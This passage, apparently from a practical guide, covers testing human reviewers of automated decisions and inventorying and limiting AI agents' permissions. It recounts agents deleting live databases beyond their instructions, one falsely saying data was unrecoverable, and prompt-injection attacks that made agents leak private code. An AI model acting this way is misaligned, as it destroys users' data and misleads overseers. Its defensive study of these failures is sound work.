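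The catch rate an organization needs depends on how many uncorrected errors it can tolerate. Suppose an office decides 10,000 cases a year, the AI gets 1% wrong, and the office could repair the damage from at most 20 errors. The AI will make about 100 errors, so reviewers have to catch at least 80% of them. If reviewers catch only 55 of 100 planted errors in a test, the office can expect about 45 uncorrected errors a year and should stop relying on the review as it stands.

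The planted errors should resemble mistakes the AI could make and range from obvious to subtle, because a test with only obvious errors would overstate how well reviewers check if they miss the subtle ones. The errors should be rare, at most one or two in every hundred cases, because people look harder when they find mistakes often. Some should come late in a shift, since the programmers' results suggest that a test in the first half-hour would greatly overstate how many errors reviewers catch. Someone has to withdraw each planted case before it affects a real person.

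At the benefits office, the test could use 60 invented recipients with fraud scores above 80, whose files plainly show that they have done nothing wrong. Spread over three months, they would pass unnoticed among the ordinary cases. If caseworkers tried to stop all 60 people's payments, the office could be about 95% confident that caseworkers catch fewer than 5% of such errors.

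## Making human review work, or replacing it

If caseworkers at the benefits office catch none of the 60 planted errors, the managers can either rebuild the review so that caseworkers really decide, or admit that the software decides and protect recipients in other ways. A memo telling everyone to be more careful is probably worse than either, because recipients would still have no working check and wouldn't get the explanations and appeals that should come with an automated decision.

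Restoring review makes most sense when a person can get information the software lacks, or when the decision takes judgement that nobody can reduce to a rule. Some laws require a human decision, like the German one that reserves discretionary decisions for officials. Acknowledging that the decision is automated makes more sense when reviewers have only the information the system has and rarely improve on its decisions. It can also be fairer to the reviewers, since a caseworker who signs hundreds of forms a day is easy to blame for a mistake they had no real chance of catching.

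### Green's objection to oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they wrongly assume people can supervise an algorithm if told to. People accept wrong recommendations and overrule right ones, and remedies such as training help only inconsistently. Green also argues that the policies do harm by legitimizing flawed systems. An agency facing doubts about an algorithm's accuracy or fairness can answer that a human has the final say, so it has less reason to fix the algorithm or abandon it. Green would require institutions to produce evidence that their staff can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

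The policies Green criticized are still spreading. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules for AI in government.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reply that the evidence is mixed, since operators have caught automated systems' errors in several studies. They argue that oversight works when the person can change the outcome, knows enough about the case and the system, can stay focused on the task, and wants to prevent harm. The caseworkers can change the outcome, but they don't open the files that would tell them when to do so. The four conditions are useful because they turn a general doubt about human ability into questions about a particular job. They don't refute Green, though, because someone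 still has to show that the job meets them, and Sterz and colleagues did not measure how many jobs do.

Another reply is that nobody should rely on review alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight as one layer of a larger risk management system. That answers Green only where the other layers exist. At the benefits office, the caseworker's signature is the only safeguard before the money stops. But repealing an oversight rule would not remove a bad algorithm, and an agency might run it without human oversight.

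### Two experiments on overseers

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. They recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either to hire for a task of adding up numbers or to lend money to, and was paid according to how well a chosen applicant had done. Some participants worked alone, while others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Participants knew which AI they had, and the researchers warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

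The professionals followed both systems equally, and neither very closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still changed their choices. Professionals working alone favoured women, but that preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. People can therefore ignore most of a biased system's recommendations and still discriminate in the same direction. Removing gender from the model did more for fairness between men and women than asking professionals to oversee a model that used it.

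In the experiment, favoring fairness could reduce participants' earnings, because the generic AI predicted better and good choices earned money. But real overseers face a similar conflict. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions were right.

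Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a maths test. Participants chose between a statistical model's estimate and another person's, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. Those who had to submit the estimate unchanged chose the model 66% of the time. Among those who could adjust it, that share was 7 percentage points higher. They were also more confident in their answers, but their answers were slightly less accurate, missing the true rank by 18.0 percentiles on average instead of 17.4.

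That loss is small. It is more worrying that participants adjusted 64% of the better estimates but only 60% of the worst ones, and made smaller changes to the worst ones. A simple explanation is that the model went badly wrong when a pupil's result didn't fit their profile, and participants could see only the profile. Experts with more information might do better, as the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County seem to have done when they could hear the caller. Still, the experiment supports Green's worry about legitimacy, because the chance to intervene made people more willing to use the system and more confident in the results without improving them.

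### How many people real review takes

An office that wants to restore review should first work out how much review it can staff. Suppose it decides 2,000 cases a day and a proper review of each takes six minutes. That is 200 hours of work a day. If a reviewer has six productive hours a day, the office needs about 34 reviewers present every day, and more on the payroll to cover holidays and illness. Two reviewers could give each case only about 22 seconds.

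| Arrangement | Cases a day | Time per case | Hours a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 2,000 | 6 minutes | 200 | 34 |
| Sign everything | 2,000 | 22 seconds | 12 | 2 |
| Review the most serious and doubtful tenth | 200 | 15 minutes | 50 | 9 |
| Recheck a random 1% | 20 | 15 minutes | 5 | 1 |

When staff are limited, it is often best to have them review only the most serious and doubtful tenth of cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching the kind of oversight to the stakes, so that people approve some decisions in advance and only monitor others. The benefits office could send a caseworker every proposal to stop someone's income and let the software renew routine payments. The routine cases would then legally count as automated decisions.

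Choosing the doubtful cases is harder. In one method that Sterz and colleagues describe, the software produces a set of possible answers that has a chosen probability, say 95%, of containing the right one. If the set has one answer, the software decides, and if it has several, a person picks among them. On some tasks, limiting people's choice to such a set made the joint decisions more accurate. But the 95% is an average, so a single answer can still be wrong, and a faulty update could make the software wrong about people with two employers while it still gives single answers for them. The office therefore also needs to check some cases at random.

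### Making each review count

Reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 150 people who read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty. In one of the three cases, a supposed AI gave an assessment that contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who saw the assessment first.

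Most of the benefit disappeared when the people who had judged independently saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change their answer. Only 43% ended up with the right answer, compared with 34% of those who had seen the assessment from the start, and a gap of that size could be chance. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases also found no lasting gain. Green accepts that deciding first can help, but these results suggest that the same person shouldn't settle the disagreement afterwards. Agudo and colleagues propose that a third party do it. The benefits office could show a second caseworker both answers without saying which one came from the software. If the two answers differed in a tenth of 200 cases, this would take another five hours a day.

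Reviewers need time to make independent judgements, and managers have to protect that time. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, reports that people who must decide very quickly tend to stay close to the algorithm's suggestion. Targets can also weaken review, as they did in Robodebt, an Australian program that ran from 2016 to 2019. It compared tax and welfare records by computer and sent people demands for repayment. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) reports that staff were supposed to review the notices, but many passed them without a proper look because management set targets for the number issued. A review team should have a maximum daily caseload, and cases above that limit should wait or go through the procedure for automated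 decisions.

The EU's AI Act doesn't guarantee that human review works. It requires suppliers of high-risk systems to make overseers aware of automation bias, but *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that a focus on suppliers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. A supplier that adds an on-screen warning still can't hire more caseworkers for the organisation using its system.

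Planted errors can train reviewers as well as test them, if someone tells them the result. Airport security has done this for years. Software inserts a fictional weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag at unpredictable moments, and the screener learns at once whether they caught or missed it. The benefits office could similarly send caseworkers a message after each planted file, showing which page should have changed their mind. This would give them the feedback that the professionals in the European Commission's experiment lacked. Managers should use individual results only for training.

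Disagreeing with the score also has to be safe for the caseworker. If only caseworkers who overrule the score must write an explanation, agreeing will always be easier. The office could ask for one sentence from the file whether they agree or disagree, which would take longer but remove the advantage of agreeing. It should treat an override as justified if the caseworker relied on relevant evidence, even if the decision later proves wrong. Otherwise, caseworkers will have the same reason to defer as the Polish job-centre clerks.

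Finally, reviewers need practice without the system. In 2009, ice disrupted the airspeed readings on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots failed to recognize and correct a stall, and all 228 people on board died. Investigators found that the crew had not been adequately trained to handle such a situation by hand. Caseworkers get some of this practice every day if they record their own judgement before seeing the software's. They should also work through past cases in which the software was wrong. The European Union's guide cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias.

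After a few months of these changes, the office should plant errors again. If caseworkers still catch too few, the office has good evidence that people can't do this job under the conditions it can afford.

### What admitting automation requires

An organization that admits its software makes decisions has to authorize it to do so in writing, with caps, an expiry date and a named person. Sometimes it won't be able to justify that authority. Green's test for automating a decision is whether the decision requires discretion and whether the algorithm is trustworthy. A benefits office that can't show its fraud score is accurate shouldn't let the score stop payments, even if caseworkers sign off on each stop. It would have to use the score for something less harmful, such as choosing which files to open.

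People need a usable way to appeal decisions that pass the test. Green objects that appeals put the burden of correction on the person the system has harmed, who may be ill, busy or unaware that anything went wrong. Only a tiny share of patients appealed in the nH Predict case, which suggests that the objection is serious. An office can lighten the burden by giving its reasons in plain language, accepting appeals by phone and continuing to pay until someone who can see the whole file has decided. Continued payment matters most, because a wrong decision then does little harm while the appeal is open. The office will pay some fraudsters for a few weeks longer and may not get all of that money back.

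Many people won't appeal, so the office also has to audit a random sample of all decisions. The share it rechecks determines how many people a new fault is likely to affect before auditors see an example. If they recheck 1% of decisions, there is a 95% chance that they will see at least one faulty case by the time the fault has affected about 300 people, whether it affects 100 people a day or 10. Rechecking 10% reduces that number to about 30, but at the benefits office's volume it takes nine auditors instead of one. These figures assume that auditors check cases without delay and recognize the fault.

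The European Union's guide points out that a sampled decision has usually taken effect before anyone reviews it, and that people outside the sample may never learn of an error in their own case. Once auditors find a fault, the office should therefore search all its past decisions for the same pattern. The guide also recommends samples that cover different groups of people and more checks where the risk is higher, since a fault that affects only a small group could otherwise go unseen for months.

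The office also needs a fallback for when it has to switch the system off. Returning to manual work is rarely realistic. At 15 minutes a case, 2,000 cases would occupy 84 people for a day, and the office probably bought the software to avoid employing them. A more practical fallback is to keep paying everyone who already receives a benefit and assign the available staff to urgent new claims. A backup supplier may also help if it doesn't depend on the same underlying model. The office should test its fallback on an ordinary working day to find any problems, such as a missing password, before it needs to rely on it.

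### Letting software check the software

Some automated checks need no AI. A rule could hold all decisions if the software is about to stop twice as many payments as on a normal day. The rule would miss a gradual increase, but if the update that raised the scores of people with two employers caused a large enough jump, the rule would probably have caught it before anyone lost an income.

A second AI system can review individual cases without the boredom that affects human reviewers. In Anthropic's experiment with a programming agent, an automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did. Judging a benefits file is a different task, so a benefits office can't assume it would get the same result.

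Relying on a checker moves the dependence to another system without removing it. Staff who once trusted the fraud score would now trust the checker, and they would have even less reason to open a file. How much this matters depends largely on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose the main system gets 20 of 2,000 cases wrong and the checker normally catches 90% of errors. Two errors would remain. But if half of the errors come from a weakness that both systems share, the checker would miss all ten of those and catch nine of the other ten, leaving 11. The office should therefore test the checker on the main system's real mistakes as well as on invented ones.

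An office can test a checker on thousands of known errors overnight and repeat the test after every update, which it can't do with a human reviewer. A checker can also give people a job they can do better. Suppose it catches 18 of the 20 errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct decisions. Caseworkers would then receive 117 cases a day, about 15% of them real mistakes, compared with 1% of the original 2,000. Five people could give each case 15 minutes, and they would find errors often enough to have a reason to keep looking. They would never see the two errors the checker missed, so the random audit has to include the cases it passed.

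## Finding out what an AI agent can do

Reviewers can stop only the actions an agent submits to them, and the maintenance agent with the administrator password could act without submitting anything. Someone has to examine such an agent's accounts and passwords to find out what it can do.

A credential is anything a computer system accepts as proof of identity, such as a password. Programs often use a token, a string of characters that they send with each request. Most tokens work for whoever holds them, like a hotel key card, so an agent that finds one in a file can usually use it. After accepting a credential, the system looks up what that identity may do. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), from a company that sells permission software, counts a permission as one kind of action on one kind of thing, such as editing invoices. A role is a named bundle of permissions. An administrator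 can give a new colleague the role "billing viewer" instead of choosing each permission separately. Read access lets an identity look at data, and write access lets it change or delete it.

Security engineers aim for least privilege, the rule that an identity should hold only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs them. An organization can't tell how far an agent is from that standard without an inventory of its permissions.

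### Making the inventory

The inventory starts with every account, key and token the agent uses or could use. Many are listed in the records of the company's login system and cloud provider. Coding agents also have configuration files, some of which record what the agent may do without asking, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). The inventory has to include any passwords and tokens in files the agent can read, even if nobody meant the agent to have them.

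Each identity needs a named owner, a reason and an expiry date. An identity that nobody will claim is already worth investigating.

The next step is to list the agent's permissions, counting only those that a system enforces. Many developers write security rules for the programming agent Claude Code in a text file called CLAUDE.md, but the model only reads these rules and may not follow them. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, compared such files from 481 public projects with the controls built into the product. Only about 4% to 16% of the security rules had a matching control, depending on how close the match had to be. For example, Claude Code can enforce "Never run npm publish" by blocking that command, which publishes code for others to download. It has no built-in control for a rule against putting customer secrets in logs, because enforcing that rule requires judging what counts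 as a secret.

Those percentages cover the rules that Yan's search method found, about two-thirds of the total according to a manual check. They measure only whether a control was available, and developers may not have turned it on. Some developers may have written their own programs to enforce other rules. Either way, an inventory copied from the text file would list many limits that don't exist.

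The inventory also needs to include the agent's effective permissions, which are everything it can do, including through roles it inherits and other systems it can trigger. To find them, a reviewer checks whether any of the direct permissions let the agent act through another identity. For example, the agent may be able to take on a second role, read a stored password, start a program that runs under a different account, or send instructions to another agent. The reviewer adds each such identity's permissions to the list and checks them in the same way, until no new ones turn up.

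This procedure can overstate the agent's reach unless it also accounts for how much control the agent has over the other system. A program may run as administrator, but if all it does on request is restart a server, the agent gains only the ability to restart that server. If the program instead runs any script the agent gives it, the agent can do whatever the program's account allows.

The inventory should also mark actions that nobody could undo in time. Anthropic graded harm by its agent on a scale that could serve as a model, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a live database, and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. The last example shows why the inventory should mark read access too. O'Reilly describes how researchers at Noma Security attacked an agent that could read several code repositories on GitHub. They hid instructions in a public post, and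 the agent copied the contents of a private repository into a public comment. Reading a file and posting a comment don't destroy anything, but nobody can make published code secret again.

Logs show which permissions the agent has used over a period, for example the past 90 days. Any it did not use in that time are candidates for removal, but some may be needed for rare tasks, such as restoring a backup.

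An agent may also use permissions that its task doesn't require. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 68,312 publicly available "skills", packages of instructions and code that people add to their agents. In 6,590 of them, almost one in ten, they found actions that a user's task did not require or permit. One skill was described as keeping a local record of the user's working sessions and drawing a chart. It also contained instructions for the agent to collect details of the computer and its command history and send them to someone on Telegram, a messaging service. A log would show the agent using all those permissions, so whoever compiles the inventory also has to check whether the task required them.

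### A worked example

A retailer's web team has an agent that updates text and prices on the company's website. The agent works under the login of the developer who set it up, and that login has 300 permissions. In 90 days the agent has used 12 of them.

One of the 12 starts the deployment system, which puts new versions of the website on the live servers. The deployment system runs as administrator and follows a script stored with the website's files. Another of the 12 lets the agent edit those files, including the script. The agent could therefore add a line to the script, start the deployment system and have it do anything an administrator can.

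Suppose the administrator account has 2,000 permissions, which include 260 of the developer's 300. The other 40 cover things like the developer's email and calendar. The agent then has 2,040 effective permissions.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identities | The developer's login; an administrator account, through the deployment system |
| Owner | The developer, who has since moved to another team |
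| Expiry date | None |
| Direct permissions | 300 |
| Used in 90 days | 12 (4%) |
| Effective permissions | 2,040 |
| Actions nobody could undo | Deleting the order database and its backups; sending email |

Withdrawing the 288 permissions that the agent doesn't use would shorten the direct list by 96%. But if two of the remaining 12 concern email, the agent would still have 2,002 effective permissions, a reduction of less than 2%, and the order database would be as exposed as before.

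The danger is that the agent can edit a script that an administrator account runs. Withdrawing the agent's permission to start the deployment system would not remove this danger, because a colleague's next deployment would run the edited script unless someone read it first.

The number of permissions an agent has is a poor measure of the harm it could do, because deleting the order database and viewing the staff canteen menu each count as one. By Oso's definition, permission to read customer records also counts as one, whether it covers a single record or all of them, so the inventory should note how much data each important permission covers.

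### How permissions accumulate

The retailer's agent inherited most of its direct permissions. Companies often give employees more access than they normally need so that unusual tasks don't have to wait for approval. This is fairly safe with people, who seldom explore everything they can do, but an agent using the same login may quickly try many actions when its first attempt fails.

Permissions also accumulate when someone grants one to get a task moving and never withdraws it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, gives the example of a purchasing agent. To avoid delays, a company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only when first deploying it. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor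 tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The activity logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The guidance calls this a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone with less access misuses to do what they couldn't do themselves.

Software updates can have the same result. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of security threats to agents' tool connections, notes that tools request more permissions as they gain features but never give them up when those features are removed. People don't reliably correct this. A user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people still grant agents too much access, and that they become less willing to grant access after an agent makes mistakes. If people at work behave the same way, a reliable agent will keep gaining access until it makes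 a mistake.

A service account belongs to software instead of a person, and when several programs share one, it has to hold every permission that any of them needs. If three agents share an account and each needs ten different permissions, each gets all thirty. The logs record only the account's name, so they don't show which agent used which permission. Administrators also have good reason to leave permissions in place, because withdrawing one could break a program that nobody remembered was using the account.

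"Don't ask again" rules turn a single approval into a standing permission. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let the agent run some shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, without asking. Five percent allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same thing, because a Python program can delete files or send data by itself. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.

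People approve nearly every prompt, so these rules may remove less real checking than it appears from the figures. Some of those sessions may also have run on isolated test machines, where an agent can do little damage. But a rule stays in force when the work changes. Someone who allowed Python programs while analysing a spreadsheet may later use the agent on a computer that holds the company's cloud passwords. Anthropic's newer automatic mode suspends the broadest of these rules, but they stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches modes. The inventory therefore has to include the saved rules as well as the current mode.

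Connections to tools and other agents can expand an agent's access without anyone granting it a new permission. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to tools. GitHub's official MCP server offers more than 90 tools, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), and most software that connects agents to such servers has no easy way to allow only the safe ones. Nearly all of this software also accepts new tools automatically, so if a server update adds a tool for deleting repositories, the agent gets it without the user's knowledge. The tool will work only if the agent's credential already permits deletion, but a broad token often does.

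### How common excess access is

Researchers can study public skills and instruction files, but they can rarely examine companies' internal systems. Most figures on what agents can access in workplaces therefore come from businesses that sell products to control that access.

Oso has the best data of these because it measured what people did instead of asking them. Its report covers 2.4 million users and 3.6 billion permissions over 90 days. Workers used less than 4% of their permissions, and more than a third had permissions that could cause irreversible damage. The permissions belong mainly to people, so the figures show what an agent would inherit from a typical employee, not what agents have. The data comes from Oso's customers, and a 90-day period misses yearly tasks.

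The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 respondents about how their organizations' agents log in. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 43% used shared service accounts, 31% let agents work under a person's identity, and only 36% gave agents dedicated identities. Respondents could choose more than one answer. According to SecurityBrief, Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about six points either way.

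The same survey found that 68% of organizations could not very clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. Those organizations would struggle with the last step of the inventory, since comparing an agent's permissions with its use of them requires a log that shows who did what. A third did not know how often they changed their agents' credentials, and a token that nobody replaces keeps working for anyone who finds it.

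Managers' confidence is not reliable evidence of what an agent can access. Alger (2026), in *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access*, reports on a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates and the security vendor Cequence Security. It found that only 33% of agents had least-privilege access, meaning no more access than necessary, yet 94% of respondents were confident that their agents did. Because the first figure counts agents and the second counts respondents, a few companies with many badly managed agents could account for part of the gap, but they could not easily account for all of it.

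The 94% also fits badly with Baron's survey, in which 74% agreed that AI agents often receive more access than they need. People may believe that excess access is common but that their own company doesn't have the problem. Randolph Barr, Cequence's head of information security, told Alger that such confidence usually comes from having a policy. He advises companies to list every agent and check whether it has its own defined access or inherited its creator's. Cequence has a commercial interest, but companies can follow this advice without buying anything.

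Few organizations have such a list. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, conducted for the identity software seller Strata Identity (2026), 21% of respondents said they kept a real-time inventory of their agents. Companies may also think they have little choice but to allow permanent access. O'Reilly cites a report from Delinea, which sells access controls, in which 74% of organizations said software and AI agents needed permanent access to keep services running, and 59% said they had no workable alternative.

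### Damage from excess access

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted its live database and backups in nine seconds. The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor. It was working in a test copy of the system when it hit a credential problem, which it tried to fix by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It searched for a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

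Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. The project's written rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless a user asked. When asked for an explanation afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but no one disputes what access the agent used.

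The next morning, the rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers reconstruct their later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Railway later recovered all the data, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Abdelwahab, a Railway employee.

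The two first-hand accounts disagree about whether the token's powers could have been narrower. Crane says every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, including some for a single project or environment, and that this token had the broadest scope available. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's website did not make the choice clear. Both may be partly right, because the project tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where they work, while Crane wanted to limit what a token could do. A token for the test system would have protected the live database, but one for managing the live website's addresses could presumably still have deleted the live data.

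A list of the permissions that PocketOS had deliberately given the agent would not have included the token or what it allowed. Someone could have found the token by searching the files the agent could read, and then checked with Railway what it allowed, because its original purpose did not show this.

The inventory would also have needed to record how the agent could delete the data. A person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Deletions through Railway's API, the interface that programs such as agents use, took effect at once and were irreversible until Railway added the same 48-hour delay there.

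In July 2025, another agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry. SaaStr was building an app with Replit, a service that writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. By SaaStr's account, the team had told the agent to stop changing the code, eleven times in capital letters. The service had no way to enforce such a freeze, so it depended on the model following the instructions.

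The app used a single database for development and live data, and the agent could write to it. The team had assumed there were two separate databases. An inventory that listed the database behind each permission would have revealed the mistake in the first week.

The agent then wrongly said that nobody could recover the data. The Stack found that Replit's beginners' guide described a way to restore an earlier version, including the database, and SaaStr did get its data back. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Replit's chief executive responded to the deletion. The company began to separate development databases from live ones. Whoever marks the irreversible actions in an inventory should test recovery themselves rather than rely on the agent's answer.

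A smaller case shows that an AI agent can harm someone other than its user. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. According to the ABC News report it cites, the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval and could not put them back. Most people would expect a booking assistant to be able to change only its user's bookings, and would see no reason to check whether it could do more.

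Agents can also give others too much access. According to Anthropic, someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the entire cloud account. An automated check stopped it because the role went far beyond the request. Anthropic published this as an example of its product working, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes go uncaught. If the check had missed this one, the person who made the request might have kept believing that the access was read-only. An organization that lets agents set up accounts should therefore check each new account's permissions against the original request.

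## Limiting what an AI agent can do

The retailer's website agent only has to change text and prices, yet it could delete the company's order database. The rule of least privilege would prevent this. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it among eight principles for protecting shared computers. The paper's main reason is that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error, so it applies even when nobody is attacking the system. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

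Another of their principles is to start from no access and add permissions, instead of starting from full access and adding prohibitions. People make mistakes with either kind of list, but a missing permission is easier to notice than a missing prohibition. If the retailer forgets to let the agent edit sale prices, the web team will notice the same day. Nobody notices if it forgets to forbid the agent from editing the deployment script, because everything still works normally.

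### Why an agent's needs are hard to predict

Payroll software does the same things every month, so an administrator can list the permissions it needs in advance. This is harder for an agent, which receives a goal and works out the steps as it goes. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent only needs to find that email. The email asks it to post a summary of recent inbox messages to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent also needs to read the inbox and post to Slack. But one message in the inbox contains an attacker's instruction to forward everything to a stranger, an attack known as prompt injection. Alice's request and the attacker's both reach the agent as text in an email, so it isn't safe to widen the agent's permissions whenever an email calls for it.

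The permissions an agent needs also depend on which plan it picks. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, compare two ways to prepare the same report. The agent could process approved records on the company's own computers, or it could retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. If it takes the second route, it will use every permission granted for that route, so a search for unused permissions will find nothing to remove. Zhou and Zhang suggest giving the agent limited access to explore, then having it look for a plan that fits the permissions it already has. It would ask a person for more only if no such plan exists.

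### Narrower credentials

The retailer should first give the agent its own account instead of the developer's login. An administrator can then grant that account a few permissions, see its actions separately in the logs, and switch it off without locking out the developer.

The company can also issue credentials that work for a single task and expire after, say, 15 minutes. A copy left in a file soon becomes useless, which would have helped at PocketOS. Expiry does much less against fast damage, since the PocketOS agent needed only nine seconds. Zhou and Zhang add that withdrawing a credential doesn't cancel a request the agent has already sent.

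Short-lived credentials were still rare in one sample from 2025. Leung (2025) reported in *Securing agentic AI* that 75% of the plugins connecting security software to Microsoft's Copilot used fixed keys, 20% used ordinary usernames and passwords, and 5% used a method with short-lived tokens. The analysis came from Okta, which sells identity software, and covered only one type of plugin.

Read-only access is a sensible default, because most tasks begin with gathering information and the agent can later ask for permission to make changes. It doesn't protect secrets, though, so an agent that reads private files should not also be able to post in public during the same task.

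### Letting another system carry out the action

An agent can do useful work without holding any powerful credential if it only proposes actions and a separate program performs them. Zhou and Zhang describe one design in which the user approves a standardized description of an operation. A custodian program, which holds the passwords, then checks the approval and carries out exactly that operation. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended a similar separation, comparing it to a bank's safe-deposit box that opens only with two keys.

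For the retailer, the custodian could be a small publishing program that accepts a product number, a new description and a new price. The agent would no longer need access to the deployment script or the administrator account.

The program that carries out an agent's requests has to check the details of each one. Suppose a user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice, but the system turns this into a general permission to send mail. As Zhou and Zhang point out, the mail server could check that permission correctly and still deliver any document to anyone.

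#### Limits on speed and spending

The publishing program could block any price change of more than 20% and limit changes to 200 prices an hour. A fault that began at eight in the evening would then affect at most 2,400 of the shop's 10,000 products by eight the next morning. Without the hourly limit, it could affect all of them in minutes. The 20% limit has to be measured from the price at the start of the day, because ten successive cuts of 20% would leave a product at about 11% of its original price.

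Spending limits are harder to enforce when agents delegate to each other. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorizes an agent to buy one item, and the agent passes the job to two purchasing agents that may each buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user gets two items. Preventing this requires a shared record that reserves the item for one agent before that agent orders it.

A lost reply can also lead to a double purchase, because the first order may have gone through even if the shop doesn't answer in time. Ordinary software repeats the request with the same reference number, so the shop can recognize a duplicate. An agent may instead rewrite the order or try a different tool, and the shop then sees a new purchase. The system should therefore count the money as spent until the shop confirms that the first order failed. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that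 checks the limit per transaction and the overall limit, reserves the amount, and only then issues a single-use credential.

#### Making actions reversible

Some actions become much less dangerous if someone can undo them. A delay before deletions take effect, like the one PocketOS's hosting company added, gives people time to notice a mistake. Backups help only if the agent's credentials don't give it access to them. A company can't undo sending an email or leaking a customer list, so it has to rely on preventing those actions.

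### Rules enforced outside the model

Written instructions to a model don't reliably restrict it, as the deleted databases showed. Progent, Shi and colleagues' system, checks every action an agent requests before a tool carries it out. Its rules can depend on both the tool and the details of the request, so they can allow Slack messages to Alice and block messages to anyone else. Progent blocks any action that no rule allows and sends the agent an error message so it can continue with the rest of the task.

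A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A conventional program then checks whether the new rules would allow anything the old ones did not. If so, someone has to approve them; otherwise they take effect at once. In the example above, permission to read the inbox and post to Slack needs approval, but restricting the Slack messages to Alice does not. If the attacker's email tricks the model into proposing a rule that allows forwarding, that rule needs approval too.

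Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks in which attackers plant instructions for the agent to find.

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No protection | 39.9% |
| First set of rules, never changed | 2.5% |
| Rules updated, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A careful person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

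The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it, though slightly fewer with some models. During attacks, they completed more tasks with Progent than without it. Only 6% of rule changes expanded what an agent was allowed to do, so a person would have had few questions to answer.

The 1.0% result depended on the rule-writing model not being fooled. It doesn't measure how well the approval step works, because the system approved everything in that test. On a second set of tests, successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the remaining ones used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

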